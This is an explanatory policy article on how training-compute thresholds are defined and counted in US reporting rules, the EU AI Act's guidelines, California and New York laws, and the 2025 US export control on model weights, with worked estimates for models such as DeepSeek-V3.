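The order did not say which figure applied. A lawyer could take "theoretical maximum" to mean the highest number on the datasheet, which gives 25,300 chips. An engineer would probably notice the words "for training AI" and leave out sparsity, which is rarely useful in training. Clark made this correction in his own calculation and remarked that the datasheet doesn't contain enough information to make it: "you just have to know!" The choice between 8 and 16 bits is harder, because developers train at both. A company with 60,000 H100s would have had to report them on every reading except 16-bit without sparsity, and a company with 30,000 only if it used the 8-bit sparse figure.

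This problem affects the model threshold less, because a developer can calculate the number of operations from the model's design and the amount of training data, without a hardware datasheet.

The two thresholds can also apply to different companies. A cluster that performs exactly 10^20 operations per second needs 11.6 days to reach 10^26 at full speed, or 29 days at Clark's 40 per cent of full speed. A cluster a quarter as large, also running at 40 per cent, can do the same work in less than four months. If operations are counted the same way for both thresholds, its owner would have to report the model but not the cluster.

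### What BIS corrected in September 2024

BIS sent a mandatory survey to developers in January 2024. In September it proposed a permanent reporting rule, printed in the Federal Register (2024), under which companies would report every quarter on their plans for the next six months. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies were over the thresholds. The main figures stayed the same, but the text around them changed considerably:

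| | Executive order, October 2023 | BIS proposal, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Network links | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s |
| Location | A single data centre | No condition |
| Sparsity | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| One multiply-and-add step | Not mentioned | Two operations |
| Fine-tuning | Not mentioned | Part of training |
| Precision of the numbers | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
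| Biological models | 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |

Adding "without sparsity" to the cluster definition ruled out using the speeds in the right-hand column of the chip table above. The note on multiply-and-add steps removed another possible factor-of-two difference in the count. Whoever made these small wording changes knew how chip makers present their speeds.

The higher networking figure probably helped to separate AI clusters from other large collections of computers. Links of 100 gigabits per second were already common in ordinary data centres, while each H100 in a typical AI cluster has a 400-gigabit connection. But the proposal doesn't specify whether the figure applies to one link or to all the links to a machine combined. The A100 usually has a 200-gigabit connection, so a cluster of A100s meets the figure only if the links are added up. The ambiguity would have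 mattered little in practice, because it takes about 320,000 A100s to reach 10^20.

Removing the single-site condition closed a more obvious gap. Under the order, a company could have split its chips evenly between two buildings connected by a fast cable and reported neither site.

BIS did not specify a precision, so the threshold was still either 101,000 H100s, measured at 16 bits, or 50,500, measured at 8. This is surprising because the agency had dealt with the same problem in its chip limits a year earlier by using total processing performance, on which the H100 scores the same at both precisions. A cluster threshold of 1.6 billion on that scale would have meant 101,000 H100s at either precision. Thea Kendler, who had briefed the public on the 2022 chip limits, signed the reporting proposal.

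The proposal also made it unclear whether the stages of a model's training should be counted together. The order's threshold applied to the operations used to train a model, while BIS's applied to those in a "training run", which BIS defined as any process by which a model learns from data. The definition specifically included fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model or shapes its behaviour after pre-training, the first and usually largest stage. A developer might use 6 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and the same number for fine-tuning. If the two stages are one run, the total is 1.2 × 10^26 and the developer must report it, but if they are separate runs, neither reaches the threshold.

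BIS did not explain the changes or say who had asked for them. It had the survey responses by then, so developers may have raised some of these points. It never issued a final rule. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*).

### Is training compute the right thing to measure?

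Some people thought the government was measuring the wrong thing, and better wording would not have satisfied them. Heim and Koessler (2024) give the fullest defence of the approach in *Training Compute Thresholds*, written at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. They argue that training compute is the best measure available for deciding which models deserve a closer look.

The reasons for using a compute threshold are mostly practical. A developer can easily calculate training compute and estimate it before the run begins, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities before it exists or count its users before its release. A cloud provider can check the figure without seeing the developer's code or data. Compute also costs money, so a high threshold spares small companies from reporting.

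Training compute must also indicate how dangerous a model could be, and Heim and Koessler rely on scaling laws to make that link. Researchers have found that as training compute increases, models make fewer errors in predicting text or other data, and the improvement follows a regular curve. Models that predict better tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm if someone misuses them, and more people come to rely on them. Each step in this argument is weaker than the one before. Anderljung and colleagues, who also favour regulating frontier models, acknowledge that prediction error is an unreliable guide to how well a model will do a particular task.

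Heim and Koessler warn against using compute alone. In their scheme, crossing the threshold leads to notification, testing and risk assessment, and the results determine what safeguards a developer needs. Regulators should be able to remove any precautions they impose on the basis of compute if these turn out to be unnecessary. They judge that the executive order mostly followed this approach.

The best-known critic is Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who led the research lab at the AI company Cohere. In a July 2024 paper, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, she called existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She saw no clear scientific support for using compute as a proxy for risk. Many techniques greatly improve a model without increasing its training compute, so a fixed threshold soon becomes a poor measure of what models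 can do.

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker neglects what the thresholds are for and misdescribes the regulations that contain them. Other defenders quoted by ABC News make more modest claims. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind a California bill that used 10^26, said the number was a clear way to exclude models that tests had already shown could not cause critical harm. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for the bill, called it "sort of the best thing we have".

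The two sides disagree less than their language suggests, because a first filter can tolerate some kinds of error. If a harmless model crosses the threshold, its developer has some paperwork to do. The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz asked what would happen if 10^26 was the size of model needed to cure cancer. Under the executive order, the developer would have had to report that model. Hooker's argument is much stronger for dangerous models below the threshold, because the filter would miss them and they would not be passed on for testing.

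*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates that a developer who trains a new model with the help of an existing one can use up to about 90% less compute. It also finds that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute for inference than is normally optimal can make up for roughly 100 times less training compute. On these estimates, a model trained with 10^24 operations could sometimes match one trained with 10^26, the order's reporting threshold.

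*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that inference scaling "threatens to break this entire approach" of setting thresholds on training compute. It also notes that the gains level off without much further research, so an old model might not make good use of 100,000 times the inference compute. Counting inference towards the threshold would be awkward, because a customer's use could then push a model over it. Inference scaling, like better algorithms, is less of a problem for a threshold meant to catch the most advanced developers, since they usually spend heavily on both training and inference.

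Heim and Koessler count it as an advantage of compute that outsiders can verify it, but Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that American and European regulators have relied on developers to report their own figures.

### Setting the level, and counting fine-tuning

People who wanted a compute threshold disagreed about setting it at 10^26. *On the Executive Order* quotes a reaction calling that number "extremely high for a reporting requirement", and replies that a much lower one would have immediately affected companies beyond the major laboratories and provoked a worse backlash. BIS wrote in its proposal that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use".

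In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) estimated that two public models exceeded the 10^26 threshold in April 2025 and forecast that between 45 and 148 would by the end of 2028. If a regulator instead covered every model within a factor of ten of the largest so far, they expected a steady 14 to 16 a year. However, a company's legal duties would then depend on what its competitors had trained, which it may not know.

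Heim and Koessler see better algorithms as a reason to lower a fixed compute threshold. They also see two reasons to raise it: as computing gets cheaper, the threshold covers smaller companies, and if the models above it turn out to be safe, there is less reason to scrutinize them.

They would leave fine-tuning out of the total. In the cases they knew of, it typically used about 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training and at most about 14 per cent, apart from one small robotics model. Downstream companies also fine-tune the same model repeatedly, and someone would have to recalculate the total each time. They accept that improvements after pre-training can be worth a 5- to 20-fold increase in compute, but adding 1 per cent to the total would do little to reveal such a gain. Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 per cent of the original training compute, because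 they find a measurable improvement in performance at about that level.

The argument that the stages after pre-training use too little compute to count is weaker now. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it said it had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, as for pre-training. Leaving out the later stages would roughly halve such a model's total.

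### The number in later laws

In July 2025, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) described 10^26 as "a standard for additional scrutiny". The order had been revoked six months earlier, but state legislators had copied its threshold, and the January 2025 federal rule on exporting model weights also used it.

California tried first with Wiener's bill, SB 1047, which applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. A developer who used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million to fine-tune a covered model was treated as having created a new one. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he asked whether cost and computation should decide which models to regulate, or whether the state should evaluate "the system's actual risks".

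A year later he signed SB 53, which kept 10^26 and dropped the cost test. It settles the fine-tuning question by adding together the compute used for the original run, later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes, but not inference. The developer in the earlier example, with 6 × 10^25 operations in each stage, is clearly over the threshold. A company that lightly fine-tunes somebody else's model does not become a frontier developer, because only the compute the company itself has used counts.

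SB 53 also has a revenue test. All frontier developers have some duties, such as reporting serious incidents, but only those whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, is above $500 million have to publish a full safety framework.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in compute costs. It also covered models made by distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the output of a larger one, if the distillation cost more than $5 million. That would have closed part of the gap that Pistillo and Villalobos describe. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 on condition of amendments that brought it closer to California's law and replaced the compute cost test with the $500 million revenue test.

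An accountant can check a company's revenue more easily than an outsider can check its training compute. But revenue is a poor guide to danger, since a start-up with billions from investors and no product can train a very large model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) go further in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* and propose that the law regulate large developers rather than models. LawAI, a legal think tank, told California's expert working group on frontier models that it preferred compute thresholds, combined with other measures, to thresholds based on the developer. It most emphasized making definitions quick to update. SB 53's definitions are harder to update than the executive order's were, because a state department reviews them every year but can only recommend changes to the legislature.

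Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, created a category of "covered frontier models" for voluntary security testing before release. The federal government classified the process for deciding which models belong in it. Dean Ball, who co-wrote the paper on regulating developers, bet that officials did this to hide that they would not be able to agree on a better threshold than 10^26, as quoted in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier*.

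## How the EU AI Act counts training compute

The European Union's AI Act, which carries fines, sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the main American figure. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply a year later. By then, companies near the threshold had to know exactly which operations to count. In July 2025, the European Commission, which enforces these duties, published guidelines with a technical annex that addresses this question. The annex is probably the fullest official attempt to specify how to measure training compute for a legal threshold.

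### The presumption in Article 51

The Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". A model falls into this class if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under Article 51(2), a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if the cumulative computation used to train it exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

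A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The American order only required reports, so an exact count matters more to European developers.

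To contest the presumption, the developer must supply evidence that its model is not among the most advanced, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Safety measures don't help its case, because the Commission considers that a model with good safeguards still poses systemic risks, which the developer must keep managing.

The phrase "cumulative amount of computation" is harder to apply than the numerical threshold. Under Recital 111, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, the total includes computation used for "activities and methods that are intended to enhance the capabilities of the model" before deployment. The recital's examples are pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training material produced by an AI model). Taken literally, the recital covers almost everything an AI company's researchers do, including failed experiments,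 because they intend all of it to improve the model.

### What goes into the total

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Its general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, and the annex gives examples on both sides:

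| Compute used for | Counts towards 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that updates the weights | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer throws away | Yes |
| Training weights that the developer later merges, averages or uses as a starting point | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | No |
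| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No |
| Training the parent model in distillation | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as one that scores answers | No |
| Recalculating intermediate results to save memory | No |

If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it counts the compute for all 100, because it needed them all to find the ten. If the experiment fails and the developer discards all the samples, it counts none of that compute. Research is exempt on similar grounds, because it improves the model only through what people learn from it.

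The law took precedence over engineering advice on synthetic data. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, assembled 15 outside experts to advise on the rules for general-purpose models. Four researchers wrote the pool's study of compute, including Lennart Heim, who also co-wrote the defence of compute thresholds with Koessler. In *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommended leaving out reusable synthetic data because it could train any other model equally well and because it is hard to audit a dataset for machine-written parts. But they acknowledged that recital 111 lists synthetic data generation by name. The Commission counts private synthetic data and exempts public synthetic data, which developers may be unable to tell apart from everything else on the web.

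The same study shows why excluding all generated data would have been a mistake. AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to work out each move and about 10^11 to train on it. Counting only the weight updates would have missed more than 99 per cent of the compute. Erben and colleagues would count the compute used to generate this kind of data because the data depends on the state of the model in training and has little value for any other model.

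The distillation exemption leaves out much more compute. Meta used about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion weights. If another company uses Llama to generate a trillion tokens (words or word fragments) of private training data for a smaller model, it must count the roughly 8 × 10^23 operations this takes, but none of the operations Meta used to train Llama. There are practical reasons for the exemption, since a company may not know how much compute went into somebody else's model, and nobody can say how much of it benefits the smaller one. But if an existing model can save up to about 90 per cent of the compute for a new one, as Pistillo and Villalobos estimate, some very capable models will stay under the threshold this way.

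### Two ways to estimate it

A developer may use any method that it judges accurate to within 30 per cent of the figure it reports. The annex describes two. The first works from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of chips, L is how long they run in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s, and U is the average share of that peak the chips achieve.

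The second works from the design of the model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, here meaning the model's weights, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per weight for each token. Processing the token takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more.

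The formula ignores the computation that relates each token to the others in the same passage, which grows with the passage's length. This omission usually makes little difference. For Llama 3.1, Erben and colleagues compared the simple estimate of 3.8 × 10^25 with a detailed one of 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6 per cent.

The Commission tried to exclude cases where the omission matters, but it seems to have copied the condition incorrectly. A footnote limits the formula to models whose number of parameters is well above one twelfth of the number of tokens in the input. A model with a billion parameters meets this condition for any input much shorter than 12 billion tokens, so the condition excludes nothing. The annex cites a 2020 paper on scaling laws by Jared Kaplan and colleagues for the formula, but in that paper the condition applies to the model's *width*, the number of values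 it uses to represent each token. A width of 4,096 is common in models with about 8 billion parameters, and at that width the formula leaves out a large share of the computation once inputs approach 49,000 tokens. The same footnote appeared in the consultation draft and stayed in after a month of public comment.

The two methods also have different errors. The hardware method counts all the work the chips did, including work that the developer should subtract, such as recalculating intermediate results. The 6 × P × D formula leaves out the compute used to generate synthetic data, which the developer has to add. Erben and colleagues found that the two estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average across 23 models. The Commission lets the developer choose either method, but Erben and colleagues recommended requiring both and taking the geometric mean, partly because a large gap between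 the estimates could reveal a mistake or an attempt to under-report.

The developer has to make its first estimate before pre-training begins, when it decides how many chips to set aside. It must notify if the estimate is above 10^25, and otherwise has to keep monitoring its compute. Under the guidelines, the duty to notify depends on the estimate, even though a model reported at 8 × 10^24 could, with a 30 per cent margin of error, have taken 1.04 × 10^25.

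### DeepSeek-V3 on both sides of the line

DeepSeek's technical report on V3 gives enough information to try both methods. The model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens and used 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same arithmetic speed as H100s.

| Calculation | Inputs | Result (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
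| Active parameters | 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Chip time | 2.788 million × 3,600 seconds × 1,979 trillion × 0.5 | 9.9 × 10^24 |
| Total parameters (wrong) | 6 × 671 billion × 14.8 trillion | 6.0 × 10^25 |

V3 has so many inactive parameters because it is a "mixture-of-experts" model. It contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. The weights in the other experts aren't used for that token, so the number of operations depends on the 37 billion active parameters.

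The chip-time estimate is three times as large because its last two inputs, peak speed and utilisation, are high. The peak speed is the 8-bit figure, since DeepSeek did most of its multiplication with 8-bit numbers. The 16-bit figure would give an estimate of about 5 × 10^24. The utilisation of 50 per cent is an assumption, though the Commission makes the same one in its examples when a developer has not published the real figure. At 51 per cent, the estimate would cross the threshold.

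The active-parameter estimate is more reliable because it doesn't depend on a guess about utilisation. If it is right, the chips achieved about 17 per cent of their 8-bit peak, or 33 per cent of their 16-bit peak. Erben and colleagues give 20 to 60 per cent as the usual range, so 33 per cent looks normal and 17 per cent a little low. DeepSeek could measure its real utilisation, which would probably bring its two estimates much closer together.

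The last row of the table shows the result of an easy mistake. The annex defines P as the *total* number of parameters, but offers the formula only for some "dense" models, in which every token passes through every weight. Someone who overlooks the word "dense" gets a result 18 times too high and concludes that DeepSeek has to notify the Commission. For other designs, its general instruction is to multiply the number of training passes by the operations in each pass, which means using the active parameters.

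The rest of V3's training changes the result very little. About 4 per cent of the chip-hours came after pre-training. DeepSeek also fine-tuned V3 on roughly 1.5 million examples, some of which another DeepSeek model had written. The compute used to generate that private data counts, including discarded attempts, but even at 10,000 tokens per example and ten attempts for each one kept, it comes to less than 1 per cent of the total.

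### What the consultation changed

The AI Office, the Commission department responsible for these rules, published a draft on 22 April 2025 and took comments for a month. Comparing the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* with the final text shows how much moved:

| | Draft, April 2025 | Final, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model | Over 10^22 FLOP, generates text or images | Over 10^23 FLOP, generates language, or images or video from text |
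| Permitted error | Approximations that change the result by under 5% | 30% overall |
| P in the formula | Active parameters | Total parameters, dense models only |
| Mixture-of-experts | A combination of smaller models | No longer mentioned |
| Company that modifies a model | Fixed limits of about 3 × 10^21 and 3 × 10^24 | A third of the original model's compute |

The Commission corrected one passage on mixture-of-experts models and made another less useful. The draft instructed developers to add up the compute used to train the smaller models that went into the mixture. The final text dropped this instruction, which doesn't fit a model like V3 because its experts are trained together from the start, so there are no earlier models to count. The draft also defined P as the number of parameters active in each pass, which gives the right answer for V3. The final text replaced this with a definition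 that works only for dense models.

The first row of the table affects the most companies. Providers of any general-purpose model have some duties, such as documenting the model, having a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training data. The Act describes these models as having at least a billion parameters and being trained on "a large amount of data", but it doesn't define that amount. The AI Office converted this description into an amount of compute by looking at real models of about that size. Its draft used four models, whose training compute ranged from 3 × 10^21 to 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. The final annex uses eight, and all but one took at least 10^23 FLOP to train.

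The Commission explains that academic groups and non-profits trained some of the original examples only for research, and that these were not typical of the models the Act should cover. The final list also includes a model with 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens, which shows how much more data developers now use for small models. Even after the tenfold increase, many models meet the threshold. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks large models, had identified at least 201 that do and another 126 that might.

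The 10^23 figure is only an indication that a model is general-purpose. A model that can only transcribe speech does not qualify, however much compute its developer used. The count for this figure is narrower than the count for systemic risk because it includes only compute that directly updates the weights.

The Commission has not disclosed who proposed each change. It lists the public consultation, the member states and the Joint Research Centre's experts among its sources. The Joint Research Centre (2025) says these experts worked closely with the AI Office between September 2024 and June 2025, so they probably influenced the draft as well as the final text. The guidelines match the position of Erben and colleagues on several points, including counting everything that updates the weights and ignoring discarded experiments. The Commission did not adopt their proposal to exempt minor activities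 from detailed tracking if together they used less than 20 per cent of the compute.

### Modified models and the one-third rule

Many companies adapt models that others have trained. Under the guidelines, such a company becomes the provider of a new model, with its own duties, if the adaptation uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The Commission expects a change of that size to significantly alter the model's abilities or risks.

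The limit is relative because processing a token takes more compute in a larger model. If a company updates all the weights, it in effect exceeds the limit by training on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. For DeepSeek-V3, this would be about 4.9 trillion tokens, or 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. The draft's fixed limit of 3 × 10^21 FLOP would have applied to anyone who trained the same model on more than about 14 billion tokens.

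If a company doesn't know how much compute the original model took and can't estimate it, the company uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is 3.3 × 10^24 operations if the original has systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 if it doesn't. For the largest models, this substitute limit is stricter than the normal rule. A third of Llama 3.1's compute is 1.27 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the substitute limit. Under the normal rule, a company could therefore use 1.2 × 10^25 operations to modify Llama 3.1, enough to bring a new model over the systemic-risk threshold, and still not count as a provider.

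The final rule also seems to have opened a gap just below the systemic-risk threshold. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations and another company adds 2.5 × 10^24. The total of 1.05 × 10^25 is over the threshold, but the second company has used slightly less than a third of the original compute. The draft would have made the second company responsible if it could be expected to know the total. The final guidelines dropped that condition, so it appears that neither company has to notify. The one-third figure is only an indication, though, and the Commission could still decide that the second company is the provider.

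The European Commission says in its *General FAQ* that the rule is meant to apply only in exceptional circumstances, so that most companies can adapt models freely. Pistillo and Villalobos would have started counting at 15 per cent. Compute is also a poor guide to how much a modification matters, since removing Llama 2's safety training cost $200. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), by another group in the expert pool, bases the decision on changes in the model's behaviour instead. That is closer to what the Commission wants to know, but a company can apply this test only after it has changed the model.

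### Compute spent after release

The Act counts compute only up to deployment, so the objection that extra inference can make up for less training applies to it too. For example, DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 to reason at length before answering. R1, released in January 2025, performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, then one of the leading models, on several tests of mathematics and programming. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that training it to reason took about 20 per cent of R1's total compute. If V3 accounts for the other 80 per cent, the total is around 4 × 10^24, less than half the threshold.

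They reply that downstream companies adopt these inference techniques, so a threshold for developers does not need to cover them. This argument was more convincing when customers added the techniques themselves, but developers now build long reasoning into the models they sell.

The guidelines do appear to cover inference that takes place during training. In reinforcement learning, the model generates many attempts for each one it is trained on. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and training on it takes six. If the developer keeps one token in ten, it uses 20 operations per active parameter on generation for every six on training. A developer who counts only the kept tokens in 6 × P × D will therefore report less than a quarter of the real total.

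For models like R1, the Act relies on the Commission's power to designate. The Commission can use benchmark results or the number of users to decide that a model trained with fewer than 10^25 floating-point operations is equivalent to the most advanced ones. This answers the legal side of the objection, because a low compute figure does not guarantee an exemption. But officials have to notice the model and build a case, which the presumption spares them from doing for models above the threshold.

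### Whether to raise the number

Outsiders have to estimate how many models exceed 10^25, because few developers publish their training compute. Epoch AI had counted over 30 by June 2025. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) gives the same figure second-hand for May 2026, but the real number is probably much higher by now. Forecasts by Erben and colleagues for dates between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007 models. Kumar and Manning expected between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028.

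Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10^26. They argued that 10^25 covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk, and that a regulator with limited staff should concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They also suggested reviewing the threshold twice a year or tying it to the largest known training runs. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) supports their point about staff by giving the size of the unit that evaluates models.

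The Act's wording also supports their case, because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and the Commission accepts that this level rises over time. The compute used to train leading models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. If that growth continued, a threshold that matched the frontier at the end of 2023 would need to rise to between 3 × 10^26 and 6 × 10^26 by mid-2026 to still match it.

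Better algorithms are still a reason not to raise a fixed threshold. R1's training compute was already well under 10^25 FLOP, and if the threshold were raised to 10^26, the Commission would have to find many more such models itself.

Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher figure for economic reasons as well, to reduce the burden on local companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission can change the number without a new law by adopting a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object.

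The Commission has been slow to use its power to change the threshold. An internal note listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that the Commission had still not committed to a change, although tens of models were about to cross the threshold. He described a conflict between keeping up with the market and giving companies predictable rules.

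The Commission does not appear to have adopted a delegated act by early December 2026, so the threshold is still 10^25. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August, and three weeks later the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. Developers whose models were on the European market before August 2025, as DeepSeek-V3 was, have until August 2027 to comply.

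## The 2025 AI diffusion framework and its control on model weights

The US Bureau of Industry and Security published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), an interim final rule, in January 2025, five days before President Biden left office. The rule required a licence to export advanced chips to anywhere in the world and, for the first time, a licence to export the weights of the most powerful AI models, which it identified using a compute threshold. Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of the rule, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it.

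### Three groups of countries

Earlier chip rules had kept even small numbers of chips away from China and a few other countries, and the new rule dealt with large numbers going anywhere else. Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries, and BIS also feared that someone could steal an advanced model from a large cluster abroad. BIS therefore required a licence worldwide for chips in the top band, 3A090.a, with exceptions for sales it thought safe.

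The most favoured group was the United States and 18 partners, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. A company based in one of these countries could buy chips for use there without a licence if it certified, among other things, that it would not rent outsiders enough computing power to train a controlled model. China, the other countries under a US arms embargo, and Macau still faced a presumption of denial. All remaining countries, including Poland, Israel, India and Switzerland, could buy limited quantities.

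BIS stated the limits in TPP, added up over all the chips. Dividing by the H100's score gives the number of H100s:

| Limit for countries in the middle group | Total TPP | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer's small orders in a calendar year, without a licence | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licences for one country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| The same, if its government gave security assurances | Up to 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
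| One approved data-centre company in one country, end of 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| The same company, end of 2026 | 4.27 billion | 270,000 |
| The same company, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

The company limits evidently began as numbers of H100s. All nine figures in the rule's quarterly schedule are exact multiples of 15,825, which is within 0.1 per cent of the H100's TPP. The schedule starts at the equivalent of 40,000 H100s and rises by 20,000 a quarter during 2025. Because the limits are stated in TPP, they would also work for later chips: a country buying chips that were twice as fast could buy half as many.

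The 50,000 limit applied only to ordinary licences, which BIS would presume to approve until a country reached the limit and refuse afterwards. It did not cap a country's total computing power, because approved companies had their own allocations on top and several could operate in the same country. BIS set these allocations about a year behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need.

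Companies based in the favoured group could apply for a single approval covering data centres almost anywhere, subject to limits on where they put their chips. An American company with the equivalent of a million H100s would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. It could have put at most 250,000 outside the favoured group, with no more than 70,000 of those in any one country.

The exception for small orders was meant to leave ordinary business alone. BIS counted purchases by the buyer's ultimate parent company, so creating subsidiaries would not increase the allowance, and it excluded sales through distributors. At 30 per cent of peak speed, 1,700 H100s need more than six years to perform 10^26 operations. But the 2,048 H800s that trained DeepSeek-V3 total 32.4 million TPP, only a fifth more than the annual allowance, so two years of small orders would have been enough for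 a cluster of that size.

### What ECCN 4E091 covered

The chip limits would have achieved little if a company could train a model in the United States and then send the weights anywhere. BIS therefore created ECCN 4E091, which covers the weights of models trained with 10^26 or more operations. In the code, 4 stands for computers and E for technology, the control list's term for know-how.

BIS explained that a model without its trained weights produces meaningless output, and that producing them takes thousands of advanced chips and several months. Someone who has the weights can also remove a model's safeguards more easily. BIS said it chose the threshold partly because models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations were already stored around the world by companies, and foreign developers offered similar ones, so a control on them would not have worked.

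A technical note explained how to count training operations and derived the formula 6 × P × D, which the European Commission later used. The note was stricter than the EU guidelines about models trained on other models' output. If more than 10 per cent of the training used unpublished data from a single model, the developer had to count the operations that generated the data. If that model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train it.

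Suppose a company spends 3 × 10^25 operations training a new model, a fifth of them on text written by its own unreleased model, which took 8 × 10^25 to train. Under 4E091, the total includes the older model's training and is at least 1.1 × 10^26, so the new model needs a licence. The EU guidelines leave that training out, which keeps the total well below 10^26.

Published weights were exempt, because the EAR do not cover published information. BIS added that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being, and that it knew of none trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also let companies adapt an open model with up to 2.5 × 10^25 further operations, or 25 per cent of a reference amount if that was higher. (The explanation printed with the rule gives 2 × 10^25, but the entry itself has 2.5 × 10^25.) This allowance made no difference at first, because an adapted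 model needed it only if its total reached 10^26, which meant the original had to have taken at least 7.5 × 10^25. Llama 3.1, among the largest open models at the time, had taken about half that.

### A threshold that followed open models

Keeping a closed model from foreign buyers is pointless if they can download a better one. BIS therefore excluded any model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best open model with the most efficient published methods. If that took 3 × 10^26 operations, the threshold rose from 10^26 to 3 × 10^26, and a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations no longer needed a licence. Later improvements in algorithms could not lower the threshold.

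BIS explained that the exclusion covers closed models *less powerful* than the best open one, but the entry compares the number of operations used in training. The two measures can differ when an open model is very efficient. DeepSeek released R1 five days after BIS published the rule, and training R1 took an estimated 4 × 10^24 operations. Matching R1 with DeepSeek's published methods would take about the same number, so the threshold would stay at 10^26. A closed model that was weaker than R1 but had taken 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train would still need a licence.

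The exclusion was also hard to apply. An exporter can work out a chip's TPP from its datasheet, but it can't look up how many operations it would take to match the best open model. The exporter could rely on any guidance from BIS or technical opinions from the Department of Energy and the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tested models. If there were none, it could ask BIS to classify the model. In effect, the legal threshold depended on continuing research inside the government.

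### When a file counts as an export

A chip can be in only one place, so chips can be counted. Under the rule, a chip that broke or moved to another country no longer counted towards an allocation. But a company that sends someone a set of weights still has its own copy, and the recipient can make more. BIS reasoned that further copying would be difficult to stop after a single leak, so it set a presumption of denial for any recipient based outside the favoured countries.

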